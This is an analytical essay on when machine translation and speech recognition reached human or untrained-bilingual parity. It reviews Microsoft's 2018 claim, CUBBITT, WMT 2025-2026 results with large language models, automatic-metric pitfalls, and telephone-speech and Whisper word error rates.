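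The machine was clearly a big advance on what people were using, but it is less clear, even from Microsoft's own ratings, that it had caught up with the translators. The main result pools three rounds of ratings on a single sample of sentences. Hassan and colleagues also tried three fresh samples, and the human translations scored higher than the same system in all three, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of those gaps was statistically significant, so each counted as parity under the team's definition. Still, three gaps in the same direction hint that the machine was slightly worse.

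### Single sentences or whole articles?

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk objected that people who rate isolated sentences can't notice errors that only the context exposes. If the example were "She dropped the magazine", either Czech word could be correct. You would need the rest of the article to know whether she is at a shooting range or in a dentist's waiting room. A system that translates one sentence at a time has to guess, and raters who see only that sentence can't tell when the guess is wrong.

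In the study, professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience compared Microsoft's translations with the human ones and chose the better version of single sentences and of whole articles. On accuracy, they were split over single sentences but favoured the human translations of whole articles.

One article was about an app for getting badly parked cars moved. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. Two of those names might be acceptable in isolation, but a reader of the whole article would think it was about three different apps.

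Läubli and colleagues also had four translators judge the English without seeing the Chinese. Leaving out ties, the translators preferred the human version in 106 of 172 choices (62%) for single sentences and 99 of 143 (69%) for whole articles. This is a separate problem for the parity claim and has little to do with context. Hassan and colleagues had asked their raters only about meaning, so a translation could get a top score even if its English was awkward.

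The experiment was small, and the translators often disagreed. But when they judged whole articles, their preference for the human translations into English was far too strong to be due to chance.

### Which texts, and which raters?

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a different flaw in the test, which was that only about half of its 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally written in Chinese. The rest came from English news that WMT's translators had put into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text and to use a smaller range of words, which makes it easier to translate. Relative to its length, the originally Chinese half had a vocabulary about 13% more varied than the translated half.

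Five people ranked Microsoft's translation, the human one and Google's for 503 sentences, which they saw in order with the neighbouring sentences visible. The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese. Microsoft's scored slightly higher on text originally written in English, but the difference was not significant.

Toral and colleagues then reanalyzed Microsoft's ratings and found the same pattern. The crowd workers had rated the human translation about 5 points higher out of 100 on sentences originally in Chinese, but the gap disappeared on the other sentences. This is stronger evidence than the new rankings because it comes from Microsoft's own raters and procedure. The reported tie came partly from averaging an easy half of the test with a hard half.

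The result also depended on who rated the translations. Two of the five raters were professional translators and three were bilingual researchers with no translation qualifications. The non-professionals found no significant difference between the human and machine translations, even on text originally in Chinese.

Five raters are too few to establish how professionals and other bilinguals differ in general, but the tie between machine and human translation partly holds if ordinary bilinguals are the judges.

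Toral and colleagues also doubted that Microsoft had compared its system with good translators. One of the human translations began "Take a look of the astounding architecture", and they suspected that inexperienced translators had done the work or that somebody had lightly corrected a machine's output. This weakens a claim of parity with professionals, but it matters less for the survey's milestone, which doesn't require matching them.

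### The Prague system

The second parity claim answers several of these objections. Popel and colleagues built CUBBITT, which translates English into Czech, one of the languages described as difficult in the survey. At WMT in 2018, it significantly outscored the agency's translation, but the raters had again seen only isolated sentences. Popel and colleagues therefore ran a new test using articles originally written in English, and raters could read each source article in full.

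Fifteen native Czech speakers scored two translations of 512 sentences from 53 articles, giving each translation up to 10 points for adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning), fluency and overall quality. They didn't know that one of the translations came from a machine. The table shows the share of sentences on which each translation scored higher. The rest were ties.

| Raters | Quality | CUBBITT higher | Agency higher |
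|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-professionals | Adequacy | 52% | 26% |
| Six non-professionals | Fluency | 26% | 48% |
| Six non-professionals | Overall | 41% | 38% |
| Six professional translators | Adequacy | 49% | 33% |
| Six professional translators | Fluency | 23% | 64% |
| Six professional translators | Overall | 32% | 56% |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one in the non-professionals' overall scores. Both groups thought the machine kept the meaning better and the agency wrote better Czech. They differed on the overall score because the professionals gave more weight to the quality of the Czech.

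CUBBITT still translated one sentence at a time, so it made more mistakes due to missing context than the agency did. Raters who marked specific errors found such mistakes in 11.7% of its sentences, compared with 5.2% of the agency's. CUBBITT still did better on adequacy overall, because the agency's translators more often added, left out or shifted some of the meaning.

The agency's instructions may partly explain that advantage. A translator who drops a redundant phrase to make a sentence read well loses marks for omission, even if a client would be happy with it. For the 2019 competition, WMT explicitly told the agency not to add or remove information, and raters saw the context. CUBBITT then scored 86.9 out of 100 and the human translators 91.2. The 2019 raters gave only one overall score, so we can't tell whether the machine would have kept its lead on adequacy.

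Popel and colleagues also ran what they call a Translation Turing test, in which 15 people judged whether each of 100 separate sentences was translated by a person or by CUBBITT. As a group they could tell the difference, but not very well. Nine of them, including three of the five professional translators, did not do significantly better than chance. Still, even the lowest scorer was right 56% of the time, and if they had all been guessing, about half should have scored below 50%. Google Translate did much worse, with 15 out of 16 people spotting it.

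### Counting the errors

Raters who score translations on a scale must each decide how much a clumsy phrase matters compared with a wrong word. To avoid this, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark every error, then applied fixed weights to the errors. Their scheme is a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a general framework for classifying translation errors.

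The translator highlights up to five errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence, and gives each one a category and a severity. Errors add points, so lower scores are better. A major error could mislead the reader and adds 5 points. A minor error is noticeable but harmless and adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it's in punctuation. Purely personal preferences add nothing, and a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25.

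Suppose a Czech story should read "She loaded the magazine. She put it into the gun. Then she waited." *Zásobník* can also mean a storage tank, and the machine gets it wrong:

| Machine's English | Error | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loaded the tank. | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| She put it in to the gun. | Spelling | Minor | 1 |
| Then she waited | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

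The three segments total 6.1 points, or about 2.03 each. Freitag and colleagues had three professionals mark each segment and averaged their scores.

They applied the scheme to the leading entries at WMT in 2020, with 1,418 segments of English-to-German news and 2,000 of Chinese-to-English. Here is how some of the translations had ranked at the conference and how they ranked on MQM:

| Direction | Translation | WMT rank | MQM rank | MQM score |
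|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| English to German | Human A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| English to German | Human paraphrase | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| English to German | Best machine on MQM (Tohoku) | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| Chinese to English | Human B | 9 | 2 | 3.62 |
| Chinese to English | Best machine on MQM (VolcTrans) | 1 | 3 | 5.03 |

The reversal is largest for Chinese to English, where WMT had relied on crowd workers. They ranked the human translation last of nine, below every machine, while the professionals rated it well above all the machines. The professionals' top rating went to a second human translation, which WMT hadn't rated. For German, WMT's raters were a mix of researchers and translators, who did better but still ranked the paraphrase last of ten. Linguists had produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could, so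 its low rank suggests that the raters favoured literal translations. Such a bias helps machines, which tend to translate literally.

The reversal seems to come mostly from using professionals as raters rather than from counting errors. Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professionals rate the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and they too rated every human translation above every machine translation. Marking errors mainly widened the gap and showed which kinds of errors accounted for it. In translations from Chinese, humans and machines made about the same number of minor errors, and nearly all of the difference came from major ones.

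Freitag and colleagues didn't test Microsoft's 2018 system, but their results make its claim harder to believe. Two years later, the best Chinese-to-English system they tested still had about 40% more error points than the professional translators. Their study is weaker evidence against CUBBITT's result because it didn't include Czech. But German machine translations did much worse than human ones on accuracy, so CUBBITT's lead on adequacy may not carry over to other languages.

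### The narrow-test date

Neither system was as good as a professional translator overall. When professionals judged Microsoft's translations or CUBBITT's in context, they preferred the human version.

Each claim holds in a narrower form. Microsoft's system tied with a human translator on the accuracy of single sentences, even when Läubli and colleagues tested it only on articles originally written in Chinese. But the tie is weak evidence for when machine translation first rivaled human translators, because it disappears once raters see more of the article.

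CUBBITT's result is more robust. Professional translators who could see the context judged that it conveyed the meaning of news originally written in English better than a professional agency did. Ordinary bilinguals also rated its translations about as highly overall as the agency's.

The narrow-test date for translation is therefore 2018. That date is too early if professionals must judge the whole translation, including its style, to be as good as a human's. Freitag and colleagues' evidence suggests that 2020 is also too early by that standard, at least for German and Chinese. But the milestone requires only a translation about as good as an untrained bilingual's, whose style would probably also be worse than a translation agency's.

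Under the survey's feasibility clause, the date could be as early as 2017. The Transformer was public by the middle of that year, and each of CUBBITT's main training runs took about eight days on one machine with eight consumer graphics cards. One of the richest labs could surely have built a comparable Czech translator within a year if it had wanted to.

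## Does machine translation now match an untrained bilingual?

CUBBITT could only translate, and it worked one sentence at a time. By 2025 nearly every team entering the WMT competition had switched to large language models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini, which also write code and answer questions. That year, the best of these models outscored professional agencies in most of the languages tested. But the survey asked about bilinguals with no training in translation, so we need to work out how a system that beats or loses to professionals would compare with an untrained bilingual.

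### How language models translate

A dedicated translation system learns mostly from sentences paired with human translations. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of ordinary writing in many languages. Some of that writing comes with translations, as on bilingual websites, and much of the rest covers the same subjects in different languages. The model can learn from it that "magazine" goes with *zásobník* in stories about guns and with *časopis* in stories about waiting rooms.

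After this first stage, called pretraining, the model only continues text. If you gave it an English article, it might well write another paragraph of the article. To make it follow requests, developers use instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, including requests to translate. They often train it again to favour the responses that raters prefer.

To get a translation, you give the model an instruction and the article, and it writes the Czech one piece at a time, as CUBBITT's decoder did. The formula for the probability of a translation is the same, except that $x$ now stands for the instruction and the whole article instead of a single sentence.

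Translating a whole document at once deals with the problem that Läubli and colleagues found in Microsoft's system. If the first paragraph puts a woman in a dentist's waiting room, the model can use that fact to translate "She dropped the magazine" in the ninth. But not every model could handle a whole document in 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that GPT-4.1 translated 97% of documents in one go and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, but Claude 4 only 68% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 27%. When a model failed, usually by losing the paragraph breaks, the organisers gave it one paragraph at a time.

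Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro also write out intermediate steps before they produce a final translation. Gemini produced 16.4 million tokens (pieces of text) for the main test and cost the organisers about $251, compared with 3.5 million tokens and $32 for GPT-4.1. The organisers couldn't tell how much the reasoning had helped.

Other systems revise their drafts. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly improve its own translation and kept every version. They then used language models to compare the versions in pairs, and submitted the overall winner.

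General and dedicated systems are now harder to tell apart, because many teams train a general model further on translation. One such model, Algharb, came first for English to Chinese in 2025 with only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Older dedicated systems have fallen well behind. NLLB, which uses a separate encoder and decoder, scored 24 out of 100 for English to Icelandic, while Gemini scored 78. NLLB is also a small model, so its design may not explain the whole gap.

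### Why the tests got harder

WMT compares the machines with a human reference, usually a translation by a professional agency. The winning group contains the top entry and any others not rated reliably lower. In 2024 the human reference was in the winning group for seven of 11 language pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Translations from English to Spanish were close to flawless.

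When most translations are that good, ordinary ratings no longer distinguish between them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-rated some of the 2024 output with a finer scheme. In one set of eight entries, WMT's ratings had put seven in the same group, while the new scheme split the eight into seven groups. The paper also found that machines had overtaken the human reference on accuracy.

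The organisers responded in 2025 by choosing harder texts. They used a model to predict translation quality from the source text alone, and kept the news articles, social media threads and video clips with the lowest predicted quality. For English news, they used only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than event reports.

The organisers looked for text that is hard for machines, which may not be equally hard for people, so the selection probably put the machines at a disadvantage. This makes a machine's win more impressive, and it means the scores understate how well machines translate an average document.

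### The 2025 results

The 2025 test covered 16 language pairs, 13 of them from English and none into English. Agencies supplied professional translations for 15 of the pairs. For most pairs, raters used Error Span Annotation. They saw the translation in the context of its document, highlighted each error and marked it as minor or major, and then scored each segment of roughly 100 words from 0 to 100.

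| Direction | Agency | Best machine | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini) | Bilingual crowd workers |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini) | University group |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | Translators or linguists |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini) | Bilingual crowd workers |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini) | University group |
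| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini) | Bilingual crowd workers |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 (Gemini) | University group |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini) | Bilingual crowd workers |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini) | Bilingual crowd workers |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | Bilingual crowd workers |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini) | Translators or linguists |
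| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini) | Translators |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini) | Translators |

For the remaining two language pairs with an agency translation, professional translators scored the translations using MQM, where fewer points are better. From English to Korean, the agency had 1.9 points per segment and the best machine had 2.5, too close to rank one above the other. From Japanese to Chinese, the agency did better, with 3.5 points to the best machine's 4.4.

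At least one machine significantly beat the agency in nine of the 15 language pairs, the agency won five, and one was a tie. The Maasai result shouldn't count for much, because even the agency's translation scored under 10.

The survey lists Czech, Chinese and Arabic as difficult languages. Gemini and one other system scored significantly higher than the agency when translating into Czech, and ten systems scored higher than it into Chinese. Arabic is the exception, with GPT-4.1 scoring 1.5 points below the agency and Gemini almost 18 points below.

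The Arabic test was unusual because it required Egyptian Arabic. Arabic speakers mostly use their local dialect in conversation and Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing. Kocmi and colleagues found that the machines often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. That is a mistake in this test, but somebody translating a contract or a news report would usually want the standard form. So the result is a poor guide to how well machines translate most written text into Arabic, and the tiny gap for GPT-4.1 is encouraging.

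### The raters matter again

The raters' backgrounds seem to have affected the results. The agency came first or tied for first in five of the six pairs rated by professional translators or by groups of translators and linguists. In the other nine pairs, rated by bilingual crowd workers or by a mixed group of linguists, researchers and students at Charles University, the agency came first only in Arabic.

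We would expect this pattern from the disputes over the 2018 and 2020 results. But nobody assigned raters to languages at random, so the languages may explain some of it. Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers and relatively little text to train on, which should make them harder for machines whoever is judging. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text, so a shortage of it doesn't explain their results. English to Chinese doesn't fit the pattern, since translators or linguists rated it and the agency did badly.

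Some of the ratings also look unreliable. The organisers list only one annotator for English to Czech, so that result may partly reflect one person's taste. English to Chinese had 39 annotators, but their scores for the same translations correlated at only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging hundreds of ratings for each system removes much of the noise but can't remove a bias that the raters share.

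The organisers checked one language, Serbian, more closely. A machine translation researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 documents, because the original annotators had missed some obviously wrong words and marked some correct passages as errors. Gemini still clearly beat the agency on both overall score and error rate. Of the 15 translated segments with no errors, Gemini produced seven, another machine translation system five and the agency three.

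The best machines were close to the agencies in Japanese and Korean, even if we trust only the professional raters. From Japanese to Chinese, the best machine had about a quarter more error points than the agency. Freitag and colleagues had found a gap of about 40% for the best Chinese-to-English system they tested from the 2020 competition. The comparison is rough because the languages and texts differ, but it suggests that machines have also been catching up by the professional raters' stricter standard.

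It is also unclear how much raters use the context they see. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human reference shared the top group, and the ranking of ten systems hardly changed when raters saw incoherent documents instead of coherent ones. Mistakes that depend on context may have become rare, or raters may be overlooking them and scoring the machines a little too high.

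### Why automatic scores can't settle it

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use automatic metrics to score translations. Some metrics compare a translation with a human reference, and others compare it only with the source text.

Automatic metrics are trained to predict human ratings, so developers can train a translation system to score well on them. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the organisers warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose between candidate translations. The human evaluation supported this concern. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but people ranked it well below Gemini overall. Its developers had used two automatic metrics as a training signal, and the organisers used closely related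 ones in their ranking.

Metrics are also bad at choosing between two good translations. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested three metrics against the 2025 human ratings. Given two translations of the same segment, the metrics picked the one people preferred 56% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance. One metric flagged 6.77 errors per paragraph, while human annotators marked 0.72.

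Worse, the metrics could give the highest score to text in the wrong language, an error a human judge would notice immediately. Kanojia and colleagues used two of the metrics to pick the best of many machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language detector flagged 154 of the picks as in the wrong language. Nine of those were false alarms in Indonesian, but 54 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh did seem to be in another language, nearly always Russian.

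Newer language models are better judges of translation quality. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that the established metrics no longer track human ratings well and uses GPT-5.6 Sol instead. It also describes WMT24++, an older test set, as mostly "solved" by the top systems, so a high score on it is of little use in measuring the remaining differences.

But language models may still misjudge human translations. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a scoring system put human-corrected machine translations in first or second place in every language pair where they appeared. It ranked translations that people wrote from scratch about 13th on average, while human raters put those translations first overall. An automatic judge whose rankings differ from people's on human translations in particular is no use for deciding whether machine translation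 has matched human translation.

### The 2026 results

WMT (2026) added instructions to the texts, such as using an informal tone or following a glossary, and counted ignoring them as an error. It also planned to leave many language pairs without a human translation and encouraged its translators to start from a machine's draft. These choices make sense commercially, but they weaken WMT as a test of parity, because a corrected machine translation isn't an independent human one.

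Kanojia and colleagues analysed the human ratings for 16 of the 23 language pairs. Six of these had a human translation to compare with: English to German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, plus Czech to German and Chinese to Japanese. None of the six had Czech, Chinese or Arabic as the target language.

Human translation from scratch had the highest average of 44 entries. Corrected machine translation came eighth when averaging over segments and second when averaging over documents. The ranking is only a rough guide because raters scored different entries on different texts.

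We can compare people and machines more fairly by measuring both against a third entry, a system from Kanojia and colleagues that picked from the output of seven models. People translating from scratch beat it by 5.7 points out of 100 on the segments both had translated. Six of the strongest machine entries beat it by an average of 5.9 points on the segments they shared with it. If we average over documents instead, people lead it by 11.3 points and the machine entries by 11.4.

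By this measure, strong machines and professionals translating from scratch were about equal. The two comparisons cover different texts, and the machines' lead comes from all 16 pairs rather than the six with human translations, so the comparisons could easily miss a real gap of a few points. Still, the 2026 data give no good reason to think the professionals were far ahead.

### Which kinds of text?

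The milestone covers "most types of text", and WMT now tests a much wider range than the news articles the 2018 claims were based on. The table shows the best score of any entry, human or machine, on each kind of text in 2025.

| From English to | Fiction | Social media | News | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 96.1 | 86.5 | 89.9 | 87.7 |
| Chinese | 98.3 | 92.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 88.4 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 80.8 |

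Speech had the lowest scores across the languages as a whole. The speech test used short YouTube clips. Most systems translated an automatic transcript that contained mistakes, but raters judged the translations against the video, so errors in the transcript lowered the scores. A translator working from a clean script wouldn't have that problem, so these scores shouldn't count much against the milestone.

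In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro again scored lower on documents that came with a video or a screenshot, averaging 74.7 on those and 88.6 on text-only documents.

The high scores for fiction are surprising, since many people expect literature to be the last thing machines translate well. One reason for the scores is that the English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story, and the organisers had too few stories to select a hard one. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that raters looking for errors can give a high score to a translation that is correct but misses the author's voice.

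Literary translators make much the same objection. A novel's translator has to choose a rhythm, keep jokes funny and make characters sound different from each other, and a translation can do all of this badly without containing an error. This convinces me that machines haven't matched good literary translators. It is a much weaker objection to the milestone, because most bilinguals who have never translated anything would also write a flat version of a novel. Even if they did better than the machine, fiction is only one type of text.

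In the Serbian check, the researcher marked passages that were exceptionally idiomatic, meaning they departed from the English wording but kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the agency's translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. A lower-ranked system reached 5.7% but made many grammatical mistakes. This is one person's judgment of 40 documents, but it suggests that machines can do more than translate word for word.

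The evidence has a bigger gap in law and medicine. WMT chooses texts that raters can judge without specialist knowledge, which rules out most contracts and clinical reports. In 2025 researchers also ran six smaller tests designed to expose weaknesses, which showed that even the best systems had trouble with specialist terms. "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", listed in the *WMT26* programme, presents the organisers' findings from a separate contest on terminology.

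Untrained bilinguals have the same difficulty. Someone who grew up speaking Czech and English may not know the Czech legal term for an easement. A bilingual lawyer would, but the survey's standard is an untrained bilingual. I expect a good language model to beat a typical bilingual on legal and medical text by a wide margin, because it was trained on so much of both. But a serious mistake in a dosage matters more than one in an opinion piece, and we can't tell from the WMT scores how often machines make such mistakes.

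### What still goes wrong

Machine translations still contained errors in 2025, when annotators marked an average of 2.2 minor and 1.0 major errors in each Czech segment of roughly 100 words, 1.6 and 0.4 in Chinese, and 1.3 and 0.4 in Egyptian Arabic. These averages include the weaker systems, so the best ones presumably made fewer errors.

In 2026, Kanojia and colleagues found 1.58 errors per segment in their own entry, including 0.55 major ones, compared with 1.22 errors, including 0.30 major ones, in translations people wrote from scratch. The entry made nearly twice as many major errors, but about a third of it came from weaker models, which scored about 16 points lower than the rest. When it used GPT-5.5 or Gemini, it was about as good as the strongest systems.

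The number of errors depends heavily on the type of text. The same entry had 0.57 errors per segment in software, 1.05 in news, 1.85 in social media and 3.16 in speech.

Machines also make mistakes that a bilingual person wouldn't. Several of the 2025 systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, and one did so for every word. Systems translating into Maasai often produced Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. Such failures seem to be uncommon among the strongest systems and in widely spoken languages, but a single one can make a document useless to the reader while barely lowering the system's average score.

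### From professionals to untrained bilinguals

WMT compared machines with translation agencies, so the verdict on untrained bilinguals depends on how much worse than an agency they would be. In most of the language pairs tested, including English to Czech and English to Chinese, the best machine beat the agency, so an untrained bilingual would have to beat a professional to change the result.

The agency beat the machine by 1.5 points in Egyptian Arabic, 3.4 in Japanese, 4.3 in Estonian and 9.9 in Icelandic. For the machine to match an untrained bilingual in one of these languages, the bilingual would have to score that far below the agency. I think most untrained bilinguals would score at least four points below a professional on these deliberately difficult texts. I'm less sure they would score ten points below, so Icelandic remains open. But Icelandic has only a few hundred thousand speakers,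 so it's hard to see how it could be one of the "most popular languages".

A weakness of this argument is that raters who mark errors may score amateurs generously, because amateurs tend to stick closely to the original and so avoid the kind of omissions that lowered the agency's score against CUBBITT. Untrained bilinguals might therefore score closer to professionals on this kind of test than they would with a reader who wanted good prose.

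The closest comparisons with less experienced people favour the machines. Microsoft's system outscored non-professional crowd translators in 2018, although some of them barely knew one of the languages. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior translators, who have more training than the survey requires, and more errors than experienced ones. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is much weaker than the models WMT tested in 2025.

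However, none of this evidence comes from the experiment the survey describes. Nobody at WMT gave the same texts to a few dozen ordinary bilinguals, banned them from using translation software, and had professionals rate the results blind. The 2025 test also left out translation into English, which is a very common use of translation. Machines are probably stronger in that direction, because they were trained on more English text than text in any other language.

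These gaps are real, but the milestone would still be unmet only if untrained bilinguals did better than professionals in many of the languages where machines have already beaten professionals, which seems very unlikely. The survey's standard is also only translation "about as good as" an untrained bilingual's, for most types of text and most popular languages. Machines can meet it even if they translate worse than professionals in Japanese and their translations of fiction are dull.

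Under its full wording, the translation forecast therefore came true in 2025. That year, WMT first used the same varied test for Czech, Chinese and Arabic, and in all three the best machines either beat a professional agency or came within two points of one. The organisers had the translations by August, when they published their preliminary ranking.

The survey's feasibility clause moves the date up to a year earlier, to the second half of 2024. It could be earlier still, because the 2024 results were already close and a direct test of GPT-4 against untrained bilinguals might have shown that machines reached their level in 2023. There is less evidence for an earlier date on Arabic and on text other than news, so I'd treat 2023 to 2025 as the plausible range and 2025 as the date by which the evidence is strong.

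## When did speech recognition match a typical listener?

Researchers in the survey forecast when a machine could transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical human. The best evidence comes from experiments that give people and machines the same recordings, but these were rare before 2024. Until then, researchers mostly argued about telephone calls and professional transcribers. In WMT's 2025 test, translation systems scored lowest on YouTube clips, partly because most worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. Those scores don't show whether machines have met the milestone, because an ordinary person transcribing the clips would have made mistakes too.

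### From sound to text

Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, is a good example of how modern systems work. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. Whisper starts from a recording, which is a list of air-pressure measurements, 16,000 for each second of sound.

Whisper converts this list into a spectrogram, a grid showing how loud each pitch is at each moment. For each column, it measures the loudness of 25 milliseconds of sound in 80 bands of pitch, then moves along by 10 milliseconds for the next. Thirty seconds of speech, the most it can process at once, becomes 3,000 columns. Vowels show up as horizontal stripes, and an "s" as a smudge among the highest pitches.

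From here on, Whisper works like a Transformer translation system, with sound in place of the source text. An encoder turns the columns into 1,500 vectors, and a decoder produces the transcript one piece at a time, using the encoded sound and the text it has already produced.

Suppose a passing bus drowns out most of the last word in "She loaded the magazine". The remaining sound might fit "mezzanine" equally well, but "loaded the mezzanine" is an unlikely phrase, so the decoder will probably write "magazine". A human listener would do much the same. But favoring likely words can also lead the decoder to write one where nobody spoke.

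When AI Impacts ran its first survey, speech recognisers divided transcription between separate models. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system in which several networks estimated which speech sounds were present. Language models, trained on text, estimated which sequences of words were likely. The system listed the 500 best candidate transcripts and used the language models to choose between them.

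### Working out the word error rate

As a formula, with $S$ wrong words (substitutions), $D$ missing words (deletions), $I$ added words (insertions) and $N$ words spoken,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where a computer lines up the two texts so that the total number of errors is as small as possible.

In *Transcription in noise*, Harrington (2026) played short clips from mock police interviews to 135 people in the UK with no training in linguistics. One speaker says "I've never got to know any of the people who work there", which is 12 words. A participant wrote "I've never got to know anybody who works there". This transcript has two substitutions ("anybody" for "any" and "works" for "work"), three deletions ("of", "the" and "people") and no insertions, so its WER is 5/12, or about 42%.

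Another participant, who heard the clip in louder noise, wrote "I didn't particularly know any of the people who work there". This has three substitutions and one deletion, for a WER of 33%. It scores better than the first transcript even though it's further from what the speaker meant.

Error rates also depend on the scoring rules, which makes them hard to compare between studies. Radford and colleagues standardise punctuation, contractions and spelling before they count errors, and on several sets of recordings this cut the measured WER by up to half.

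### The telephone tests of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016, a few months after the survey, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft announced human parity on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. The set has two parts: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Five months later, IBM reported a slightly more accurate system and a much lower estimate of human error. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) lists IBM's figures alongside Microsoft's.

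| Transcriber | WER on Switchboard | WER on CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three professionals, before checking | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| IBM's best professional, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The companies got different figures for human transcribers because they measured different things. Microsoft already sent a transcription firm dozens of hours of speech every week, and one week it included the test calls without comment. The firm handled them as usual, with one person transcribing each call and a second correcting the transcript.

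IBM's contractor chose three transcribers based on their past work and had a fourth, more senior transcriber check their transcripts. They listened to each recording three or four times on the first pass and spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of speech. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that they also knew they were taking part in an experiment.

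Microsoft's professional transcribers made far more errors on CallHome than even the worst of IBM's three did before any checking, so the gap isn't mainly due to IBM reporting its best transcriber's result. Saon and colleagues attribute most of the difference to missing words, which suggests that Microsoft's transcribers hurried through the mumbled parts. IBM measured what skilled people can do when they try hard, rather than the everyday work that Microsoft measured.

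IBM was right that machines had not matched the best a person can do, but the survey's standard is a typical human, who has no practice at transcription and won't listen to a call four times. On Switchboard, IBM's system did better than two of IBM's three professional transcribers did before the senior transcriber corrected their transcripts. An ordinary person would probably have done worse than all three.

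A more serious objection is that the machines had an unfair advantage on Switchboard. Of the 40 people in the test, 36 also appear in the training recordings, and Saon and colleagues say their system is very good at memorising how particular people speak. The system's error rate nearly doubled on CallHome, which was less like the training data, while that of IBM's best transcriber rose by only a third.

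### What Whisper changed

Speech recognition systems had already shown the same weakness on easier speech. Radford and colleagues recall that in 2015 Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, compared with 5.8% for people. By 2022 the best systems had reached 1.4%, but systems trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person on other kinds of recording.

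The researchers suspect that the tests compared two different abilities. The machines were trained on hundreds of hours of recordings just like the ones in the test, while the people listened without any practice. A fairer test would use recordings unlike any the machines were trained on.

Whisper had a standard design but unusual training data. IBM had trained its telephone system on just under 2,000 hours of speech, while OpenAI gathered 680,000 hours of internet audio that came with transcripts, regardless of the microphone, room or accent.

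Nobody had prepared these transcripts for training, and many were bad. Some covered only part of the recording, and others were the output of older recognisers, whose mistakes Whisper might have learned to copy. OpenAI filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those all in capitals or without commas. It also trained a first version of Whisper, looked at the sources where that version made the most errors, and removed the worst of them.

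More data helped a lot at first and then less. A medium-sized version trained on about 3,400 hours had an average word error rate of 30.5% on English. The rate fell to 10.9% with 54,000 hours and to 9.9% with the full set.

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a 2020 recogniser that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech, both had a WER of 2.7% on clear LibriSpeech recordings. Across 13 other sets of English recordings, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%. But Whisper's WER on Switchboard was 13.8%, far above the error rates of the specialised systems from 2016 and 2017, although the scoring rules differ.

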